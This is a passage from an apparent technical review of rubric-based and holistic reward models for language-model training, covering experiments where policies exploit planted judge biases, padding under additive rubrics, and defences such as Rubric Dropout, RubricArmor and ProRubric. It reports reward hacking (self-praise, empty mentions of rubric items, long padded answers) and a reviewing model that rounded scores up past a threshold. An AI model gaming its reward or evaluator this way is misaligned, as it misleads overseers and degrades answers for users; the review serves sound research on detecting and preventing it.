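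The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on instruction-following prompts from the VerInstruct dataset and medical prompts from HealthBench. Exploitation appeared in six of the eight combinations. It was considered to have started once the biased and unbiased scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Prompts | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation (step) | Test score after training |
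|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was less common in successful ones. Within each dataset, exploitation started later when the odds ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature that tends to accompany good answers spreads along with them, so the policy soon receives the bonus often enough to learn from it. With only three cases per dataset, the pattern is plausible but not established.

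The policy did not exploit the bonus in two combinations, blessings on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. The researchers think it produced these features too rarely to discover the bonus in the available training time. A judge's bias may therefore cause damage in one task but not in another.

Once a policy began exploiting a feature, the feature usually spread quickly through its answers. The format spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. On VerInstruct, the share of answers using the format took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

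Training without a planted bias raised test scores from 31.7 to 33.3 for instruction following and from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench. Every run in which the policy exploited a planted bias scored lower, and four of the six ended below the untrained model. The bonus doesn't depend on the rubric, so a policy could presumably exploit the same preference in a holistic judge.

Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent to identify when exploitation began from training logs. The agent had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. The best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases, probably because detecting a gradual change in style requires comparing early answers with late ones.

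### Changing the criteria at every step

When the rubric is fixed, a policy can earn reward from the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by ignoring a random subset of the criteria each time it computes the reward. It scores all the answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

Suppose criterion k has weight w_k, and δ_k is an answer's verdict on it minus the group's average verdict. If each criterion drops out with probability f, the answer's lead over the group average, before standardization, has mean and variance

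$$(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

A lead of 4 points that comes from a single criterion disappears on half the steps when f is 0.5. If four criteria contribute one point each, some of the lead usually survives. Dropout therefore makes the training signal noisiest for answers that depend on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

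The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the policies on a hard subset of HealthBench and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's medical score from the reference judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. In science, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The table shows average reference scores over steps 400 to 600.

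| Policy size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest policy's reference score fell by 16.4 points with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without. Peak scores were about the same either way, so a developer who can occasionally check scores with a stronger judge would do better to stop training at the peak. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave a worse result than dropping none. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ, also gave a worse result than dropping none.

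Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because one can keep rewarding a behavior when another is dropped. For example, a medical rubric on a common elbow injury in children has separate criteria for the age range, the peak ages and the broader range of ages at risk. If three criteria reward the same behavior, 50% dropout removes all of them on only one step in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the shared reward disappears on about half the steps.

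Block Dropout raised the reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout across the two subjects and three policy sizes. The largest gain is doubtful because it comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, the only case with two runs of each method, and the two pairs of runs disagree. Block Dropout scored 25.9 and ordinary dropout 23.1 in the pair that Yang and colleagues report as the main comparison, but they scored 25.1 and 26.2 in the other pair. The two runs of ordinary dropout differed by 3.1 points, more than any medical gain that Yang and colleagues report for either method. The science gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points for the largest policy are more convincing, although each comes from a single run.

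Dropout can also remove a criterion that should always count. In the dosing question, 50% dropout would remove the dose criterion on half the steps, and the clear but wrong answer could then score higher. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria but didn't test this. Dropout also can't add an attribute that the rubric lacks. Yang and colleagues' reference judge used rubrics too, so their experiment doesn't show whether dropout prevents the kind of padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

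### Adding penalties for known faults

The most direct response to an imbalanced rubric is to add penalties for padding, false claims and attempts to influence the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing such penalties but didn't test them. They cite an instruction-following project in which policies wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge, and the developers added criteria against these self-evaluations.

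Results on HealthBench weakly suggest that penalties help. Its rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, compared with 8.6% in the training rubrics. When the panel compared the trained policy with the original model, its choices with and without rubrics agreed in 58.5% of cases on HealthBench prompts and 27.8% on the training-style prompts, excluding ties. But physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, and the prompts differ too, so the penalties may not explain the higher agreement.

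Penalties cover only faults someone anticipated. They are also hard to apply, because checking that an answer contains no false statement means checking every statement. If the reward gives credit for avoiding faults, even a blank answer earns that part of the score, so heavy penalties could teach a policy to say too little.

### Updating the rubric during training

An alternative to anticipating every fault is to revise the rubric as faults appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show when this works. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the improvement in overall quality per unit of resources spent on it:

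$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

U is overall quality, C is resource use and s_i is the level of attribute i. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity is 1/(2s_i). It starts at 0.5 each for revenue and engagement, and 0.07 each for diversity and well-being, so the designer is right to reward revenue and engagement first. Once all four levels are at 5, the sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop or change the reward.

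Rewarding the most sensitive attributes provably improves overall quality as long as the system stays close to its current state and gives up an omitted attribute only to improve a rewarded one. Without the second condition, the system could, for example, give up a great deal of diversity for almost no revenue, and the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Judge errors break this condition, because a policy that fools the judge can give up conciseness and earn a higher score without improving any rewarded attribute.

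Updating the rubric also requires someone to notice what is getting worse, which can't be seen from the rubric score. A developer could check by regularly running Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison without rubrics, then add a criterion for any quality that has declined. GRPO allows such changes between steps, provided that every answer in a group is scored with the same version of the rubric. The policy can still exploit each new gap until the next check.

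### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in the rubric before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, has a language model try to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a separate quality judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. A reviewer then checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without an accepted change.

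In one example, the question is the capital of France, and the original rubric checks only for Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location.

On nine sets of paired answers, the revised rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in a single step and 74.0% for the strongest rival method. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but didn't try to make them bad. The number of criteria barely grew, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

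The researchers then trained three small policies with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it raised the win rate on a length-adjusted chat benchmark from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the strongest competing method. For the more capable Qwen3-4B, the win rate rose only from 40.0% to 42.4%, and training with rubrics written in a single step gave 41.7%.

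The gains after adjusting for length suggest that the policies weren't just padding their answers, but this is indirect evidence about reward hacking.

The method also depends on a holistic judgment, because the quality judge must decide whether a defect makes the whole answer substantially worse. In the main experiments, one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the attacks, judged their quality and revised the rubrics. If it doesn't recognize a fault in the rubrics, it can't repair it, and the policy may still find that fault during training.

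## Direct comparisons of the two designs under optimization

A clean comparison would optimize the same policy against both designs, using the same judge, data and amount of optimization. Most of the closest experiments also change something else, such as the number of parameters the reward model fits or whether the judge sees a reference answer.

### Weighted features against a learned preference score

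An early comparison favored decomposition. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model to score answers on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and repetitiveness, and added the answer's length as a fourteenth. They used a weighted sum of the features as the overall score, and fitted the weights to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. For the holistic reward model, they fine-tuned the same language model, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL, on the same data to output a single score.

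Each reward model picked the best of 16 answers written by a smaller model. Claude 2 then compared the pick with a random answer from the same 16. The table shows how often Claude 2 preferred the pick, with standard errors.

| Reward model | Assistant dialogues | StackExchange questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted features, scored by Flan-T5-XL | 0.742 ± 0.034 | 0.580 ± 0.045 |
| Single score from fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL | 0.588 ± 0.030 | 0.564 ± 0.037 |
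| Weighted features, scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.810 (one trial) | 0.672 (one trial) |

On the dialogues, the weighted features lead by more than three standard errors when Flan-T5-XL scores them, but their lead of 0.016 on the StackExchange questions could easily be due to chance.

Go and colleagues also repeated Gao and colleagues' test with a fixed reference model, selecting from up to 256 answers. The gap between proxy and reference score widened for both designs, but for the weighted features it was smaller and appeared later.

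Besides decomposition, the two models differ in how many parameters they fit to the comparisons. The decomposed model fits 14, while the holistic one can adjust 3 billion, so the holistic model has far more room to learn accidental patterns. Two decomposed models fitted to separate halves of the data agreed closely, which supports this explanation. But they used the same feature scorer, so they would also share its mistakes.

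One of the 13 features, helpfulness, is nearly an overall judgment, and it had the largest weight in the GPT-3.5 version. Some of the advantage may therefore come from prompting a model instead of fine-tuning it. A single prompted helpfulness rating would be a useful control.

### Training both kinds of score together

Attribute ratings can also improve a holistic score without being part of the final reward. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained one network with two outputs. One output, r_s, fits people's choices, and the other predicts human ratings of several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. Training minimizes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the choices plus the squared error on the ratings.

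The researchers optimized a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO, and separately used best-of-n selection with up to 405 answers. The prompts came from a different source than the reward models' training data, and a larger preference model supplied the reference score. Averaging a preference score with the output of a separately trained attribute model steadily raised the reference score under PPO, but in best-of-n selection the combination did worse than the preference score alone, apparently because the attribute model was weak.

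Joint training avoided this problem. The reference score rose throughout both tests and was higher than with any rival method. Using the preference output alone worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute scores, so most of the benefit seems to come from training the shared network on the attribute ratings. A developer who uses only the preference output gets a reward that is harder to exploit but is still one unexplained number.

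Joint training also used human ratings that the ordinary preference model was not trained on, and this extra information could account for much of the gain. When the base was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, optimizing against the ordinary preference score led to no clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. Under their assumptions, an answer with preference score r_s has an average attribute score of at least c·r_s − ε for some constants c and ε, so a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. One of these assumptions is that the network's internal features are bounded, which means both scores are bounded too. A large enough ε therefore always makes the inequality hold, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is small compared with the range of the scores.

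### Judges with and without a rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* compared a judge that rates answers directly with one that also reads a rubric. In the most controlled version of the comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The judge rated answers from 1 to 10 in every case.

| What the judge saw besides the prompt and answer | Test score |
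|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The best rubric beat the direct rating by 12 points, but a reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points. The fairest comparison gives the judge either no extra information or a rubric written without a reference answer, and there the rubric adds 8.1 points. Medical knowledge that the judge lacked and a stronger rubric writer supplied could explain some of this gain, but probably not most of it, because a rubric written by the small model Qwen-7B-Instruct gave 31.9% in a similar run.

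HealthBench itself scores answers with rubrics, which favors policies trained on rubrics. The gains were smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where the best rubric method beat direct rating by up to 7% in relative terms.

Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. Policies trained with a rubric scored 0.250 to 0.279 across judges of different sizes, compared with 0.220 to 0.254 for policies trained without one.

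All three rubric rows in the table use whole-list scoring, so they support giving the judge a list of criteria but don't support adding up separate verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with the additive rule, and whole-list scoring did better overall. An additive reward that used the same criteria for every prompt did poorly because it missed what each question required.

Chen and colleagues state in their survey that checklists of independently verifiable items consistently outperform scalar reward models, citing Viswanathan and colleagues' (2025) work on checklist feedback. "Consistently" is too strong, given the StackExchange result and the failure of the separately trained attribute scores in best-of-n.

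### Errors among the best answers

A different argument for rubrics starts from the question of which scoring errors do the most harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, consider a policy that maximizes its reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy. The best such policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

$$e^{r/\beta}$$

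where r is the proxy score. When β is small, answers near the top of the proxy's ranking dominate.

Suppose the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the average is 0.5, and the proxy only rearranges their order. The paper's formula then gives the following average quality after optimization:

| Proxy's ranking | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.98 |
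| Best 10% of answers in reverse order | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Worst 90% of answers in reverse order | 0.64 | 0.97 |

The KL divergence is 1.3 in the middle column and 2.9 in the last, about the same as choosing the best of 9 answers and the best of 49, respectively. Errors among ordinary answers do far more damage than a mistake among the best answers when optimization is mild, but they hardly matter when it is stronger, and the mistake among the best answers then does more damage.

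This setting leaves out some of the worst failures. It gives all answers of equal quality the same proxy score, so it can't represent a bonus for length. Reversing the order of the best 10% of answers also does limited harm, because average quality approaches 0.9 as optimization gets stronger. Average quality falls below its starting level only if the proxy ranks bad answers near the top.

The argument applies equally to holistic rewards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues favor rubrics for a practical reason. The policy rarely writes excellent answers, so examples of them have to come from stronger models. A reward model trained on those examples may learn the stronger models' style, whereas a rubric can list what makes the answers good and leave out the style.

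One method scores a pool of strong answers with the current rubric, takes the top two, and has GPT-4.1 add criteria that distinguish them. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with the resulting rubrics and compared it with a stronger version of the same model. On health questions, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model in 21.7% of cases when it was trained with the initial rubrics, 26.5% with rubrics refined by one comparison of excellent answers, and 34.4% with rubrics refined by four comparisons drawn from a more varied pool. Fine-tuning directly on excellent answers gave 25.8%, better than training with the initial rubrics.

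GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so its preferences may have shaped both. These runs compare better rubrics with worse ones, so they support the advice about how to write a rubric more than decomposition itself.

### The same criteria, added up or judged as a whole

The most informative experiments keep the criteria fixed and change only how the judge's judgments are converted into a reward. In November 2026, a team reported training its 31-billion-parameter medical model for 200 steps with the additive rule and, separately, with whole-list scoring, then evaluating both versions on two sets of health conversations. The length-adjusted score penalizes each character beyond 2,000 and adds credit for shorter answers.

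| Test | Additive, raw | Whole-list, raw | Additive, adjusted | Whole-list, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.30 | 64.07 | 44.57 | 53.45 |

The policy trained with the additive rule came to write answers about twice as long as the others. The length adjustment implies averages of roughly 8,700 and 4,400 characters on HealthBench Hard. During training, the additive policy met 89.6% of the positive criteria, while the policy trained with whole-list scoring met 72.9%.

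Which policy is better depends on how heavily length is penalized. On HealthBench Hard, the two tie at a penalty of 1.3 points per extra 1,000 characters, and the official adjustment subtracts 7.8. On HealthBench Professional, they tie at 0.9 points, and the adjustment subtracts 2.9. Both adjustments therefore favor the policy with shorter responses. The developers suggest that a judge reading the whole list stops raising its score once further details no longer change its overall assessment, while the additive rule adds points for every remaining criterion a response meets. They used whole-list scoring for this stage of training. The comparison appears to rest on one run of each method.

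*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the same choice with three training runs per method and many more controls. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts, most of which had rubrics of 20 to 30 criteria. They measured coverage, the policy's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, and appropriateness, its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on. One example of an appropriateness criterion is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

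| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Additive rule | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, whole-list scoring | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

The additive rule raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of that loss. Whole-list scoring recovered 38% of it and also improved coverage. On Qwen3-8B, appropriateness was 29.5 with the additive rule and 47.6 with whole-list scoring.

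In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness under the additive rule fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

In one case the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained with the additive rule replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. The ProRubric policy met both criteria with a reply of 5,277 characters.

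### How grouping changes the incentive

ProRubric, the method the paper proposes, divides each rubric into two to five groups, and a group earns credit only if the answer meets all its criteria. With q_i equal to 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where I_k is the set of criteria in group k and W_k is the sum of their weights. If the policy meets each criterion independently, improving its chance on one criterion pays in proportion to its chance of meeting all the others in the group. Take a group of four equally weighted criteria. If the policy meets each of the other three half the time, the fourth is worth half of what the additive rule would pay for it. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the fourth is worth 2.9 times as much. The policy therefore gains more from completing a group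 than from collecting easy points across the rubric.

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, such as a rule that the group fails if the answer delays urgent care. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points.

A high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another. One training prompt describes neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups, with weights of 59 for recognizing the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the expected tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that fails to recognize the emergency can still earn 75% of the reward.

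ProRubric's judge gives one verdict per group, so ProRubric adds up a few small holistic judgments. Merging everything into a single group left appropriateness at 36.9 but lowered coverage to 33.5. With only one yes-or-no verdict per answer, about two thirds of the GRPO groups had identical rewards and gave the policy no training signal.

The additive judge in this study received all the criteria in one request and returned a verdict on each. Huynh and colleagues found that this format can make a judge mark criteria as met too often. Using a separate request for each criterion might have improved the additive rule's results, but the policy would still have been rewarded for every extra item.

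### Other explanations for the decline

Length alone doesn't explain the result. Halving the response limit made the additive policy's answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1. Appropriateness also didn't improve, at 25.3, when the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate items from the score, and penalized needless tests.

A KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning.

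| Strength of KL penalty | Additive: coverage | Additive: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| 0.005 | 28.8 | 25.8 | 30.2 | 36.9 |
| 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 48.0 |
| 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 |

At the strongest setting, both policies stayed close to the untrained model. The gap in appropriateness was 4.3 points, just short of the 5-point threshold the researchers had set in advance.

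A missing attribute explains some of the decline. When the researchers added a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, the additive policy's appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as it did with grouping. Whole-list scoring and the extra criterion together raised it to 44.1. Some improvement was likely because the new criterion is almost the same as the physicians' criteria, but the result still fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics leave out important faults. The combination rule and the attribute list both seem to matter, though fixing both still left the policy 10 points below the untrained model.

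Ordinary fine-tuning on high-scoring example answers released with the rubrics scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than training with any of these rewards, and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench coverage. But it lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 41.1% to 36.0%, while the additive rule and ProRubric both raised it.

Another model assigned all the appropriateness scores. On a separate set of answers labeled by physicians, this judge's agreement with them was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. A judge from a different model family also ranked the additive policy last. When judges compared answers without a rubric, they disagreed on whether ProRubric had improved on the untrained model, so its advantage over the additive rule is more certain than its advantage over the untrained model.

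### Testing the reward before training

The researchers also looked for the bad incentive before training any policy. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit | Additive rule | Same criteria, grouped | Whole-list scoring | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
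| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The additive rule gives a large reward for simply naming an item and no penalty for recommending a needless test. A policy that deletes its key advice and names one item would gain a net 6.4 points, if the effects of the two changes add together. The same changes would gain almost nothing under whole-list scoring or ProRubric.

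Under every reward, deleting the key advice lowers the score by at most 2.2 points, only about twice the effect of harmless rewording. Whole-list scoring and ProRubric mainly stop padding from raising the score, and they do little to increase the reward for including the key advice.

A developer can run this test on any reward that returns a score, including a holistic one, and it takes far less compute than a training run. It covers only the edits someone thinks to try.

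### Results outside medicine

The additive rule didn't lower appropriateness in every domain. The researchers compared four domains using the same four criteria: whether an answer puts the main request first, fits the user's situation, includes only useful material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table also shows how much the additive reward changed when an edit named an item or added relevant detail that no criterion required.

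| Domain | Change in appropriateness, additive | Change, ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for extra detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The decline was largest in medicine, where empty mentions raised the reward most. The science criteria require derivations, so naming an item earned no reward, but the policy could still gain reward by adding correct material that the user didn't need. The writing results are hard to explain this way, because extra detail raised the reward almost as much as in medicine, yet the answers improved. The researchers suggest that the writing policy may work the added material into the text instead of appending it, but they leave the question open.

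The domains also differ in their rubrics. Science questions averaged 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while the other domains had 27 to 32 positive ones. Four domains aren't enough to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the rubric.

Whole-list scoring of the same criteria beat the additive rule by 5.1 to 5.9 points in three dialogue runs and by 7.6 points in the single writing run. In science, it led by only 0.5 to 3.2 points, and ProRubric's rewritten groups did better.

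The science result depends on how much a reader values completeness. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the additive policy to the untrained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, but another preferred the untrained model in about 90% of the pairs it decided. The additive policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges weighed those qualities differently.

For some tasks, users want complete answers. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of the research literature, the additive rule scored higher than ProRubric, by 62.9 to 61.1 with the smaller model and 65.8 to 64.9 with the larger one. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they are in the expected direction. The ProRubric policy tended to summarize the main methods and sometimes left out niche ones that the additive policy listed.

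## What an auditor can see in each design

An auditor mainly wants to know what a reward model rewards, whether each score measures what it is named for, how much each attribute counts in practice, which bad answers score well, and what changed during training. The auditor can read some of this directly from a decomposed model's rubric and formula. With a holistic model, the auditor has to infer all of it from the scores, the training data or the network's internal state.

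### What the model rewards

An auditor of a decomposed model starts by reading its list of attributes. ArmoRM has only 19, so its list is quick to read. A doctor who read the attributes in the dosing example would notice, without running the model, that none of them covers warnings.

Other faults are harder to spot. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) list nine ways a rubric can fail, including vague wording, missing or duplicate criteria, and criteria that a poor answer can easily satisfy. They planted eight of these faults, one at a time, in 60 expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to identify each one. It was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A classifier using 17 statistical measures reached 75.0%, but it compared each damaged rubric with the original,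 which an auditor wouldn't normally have.

A holistic model has no list of criteria to read, so an auditor might start with preference data like the data it learned from. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for surface features that predict which answer people or models preferred, without specifying those features in advance. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard test set, one kind of apologetic refusal multiplied an answer's odds of being preferred by 161. Refusing is often correct on such prompts, so this isn't necessarily a flaw in the data, but a reward model could learn to reward the apology instead of the judgment behind it. The search doesn't show whether any particular model has done so. It also misses patterns that its features can't express. In the precise instruction-following part of the test set, none of 95 candidate features was significant.

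### Whether a score measures what its name says

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a judge compared answers overall and on five named criteria, including correctness, conciseness and style. Across the tested models, the style scores correlated perfectly with the overall scores, while conciseness correlated only weakly. Either style dominated the overall judgment or the overall impression determined the style score, and an auditor can't tell which from the labels alone.

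A judge can also notice a fault without lowering the score enough. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a language model reviewing research materials that contained planted faults. The model flagged one kind of fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases but didn't lower the corresponding score as far as the rubric required. In 17 of the 23, it rounded the overall mean up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. The paper suggests having the model list its findings, then using a fixed rule to compute the verdict from them. Judges can also explain their verdicts, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that these explanations are after-the-fact rationalizations and don't replace human review.

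An auditor can check more directly by editing one quality of an answer and comparing all the scores before and after. If the auditor changes only the dose in a medical answer, the correctness score should change and the clarity score should not. If clarity changes too, the halo effect is a likely cause. Each edit requires rewriting the answer once and scoring it again.

A holistic score has no component names to check, but an auditor can test explanations of it in a similar way. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. Suppose the explanation is that the reward model favors concrete examples. The researchers add examples to the lower-scoring answer and remove them from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second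 lowers it. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed both tests.

| Reward model | GPT-4o's explanations | Best explainer trained on edit results |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1 | 45.3 |

If edits moved the score up or down at random, and any change in the right direction counted, about 25% of explanations would pass. Most of these explanations fail, even when they come from a model trained for the task. The edits may cause some of the failures, since adding examples also makes an answer longer. An auditor should test a written explanation of a holistic score before trusting it.

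### How much each attribute counts in practice

With a decomposed model, an auditor can read the nominal weights and calculate the effective weights from saved attribute scores with little computation. Deciding whether those weights are right takes outside judgment. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in 48 of the expert-written rubrics with ratings from a panel of five experts simulated by GPT-5.5. In 10 of the 48, the criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. Across all 60 rubrics, an answer that failed only the essential criterion with the least weight would still keep 95% of the score on average. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but human experts might disagree with the simulated panel about which criteria are essential.

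An auditor can estimate the weights behind a holistic score by rating many answers on a set of attributes, then using regression to find the weights that best predict the model's scores or choices. Decision researchers call this policy capturing, and Dawes described examples that model judges' own decisions.

The method can work well when the researcher controls the options. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a weighted sum of candidates' characteristics explained 90% of the variation in Gemini 2.0's scores for synthetic job profiles. More experience than the job required raised the score by only 0.07 points, but too little experience lowered it by 2.25 points. An auditor would learn from this that the model treats experience almost as a minimum requirement.

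Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, applied the same idea to 21 language-model judges and 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge chose the better answer overall and separately compared the two answers on 87 attributes. The researchers then fitted

$$P(\text{judge prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_k w_k d_k)}}$$

where d_k records which answer the judge thinks has more of attribute k, w_k is the attribute's weight and b is a constant. The fitted weights predicted about 82% of the choices. They were stable when the researchers split the data in half, but they differed between judges. One version of Google's Gemma model gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

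Even when two of the judges preferred different answers overall, they agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. But in those cases they agreed only 64% of the time on factual accuracy and 66% on the correctness of the final answer, compared with 50% by chance. An auditor often needs the scores for these two attributes most, but they can be the least dependable.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether a rubric controls how a judge weights attributes. They chose the six attributes that best predicted a set of reference labels and told the judge to use them as criteria. One small judge then agreed with the labels more often, but its fitted weights moved further from those that best predicted the labels. The written criteria don't reveal how the judge combines them, so whole-list scoring needs this kind of regression as much as a holistic model does.

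Policy capturing has three main limits. It describes the model's behavior, but the model may not compute anything like a weighted sum internally. It also separates attributes poorly when they occur together. If length and detail have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated weight is about five times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Finally, a good fit on ordinary answers can hide a serious error, as it did with the additive approximation in the detail example.

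The more attributes an audit covers, the more answer pairs it needs. By Dawes's rule of thumb, 87 attributes require about 1,300 to 1,700 pairs. Cao and colleagues had each judge compare the answers in a pair on every attribute, in both orders. Auditing one judge this way would take roughly 230,000 to 300,000 model calls.

### Finding bad answers that score well

The most thorough audit method for rubrics comes from Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*. It covers rubrics meant for use across many prompts, where a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 10. The audit has four tests:

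- Structure: three language models vote on whether each criterion covers a single behavior, is consistent, is concrete, has a clear scope and can be checked from the available material.
- Reliability: researchers measure whether different judges agree, whether one judge repeats its verdicts, and whether the scores survive rewording of the criteria.
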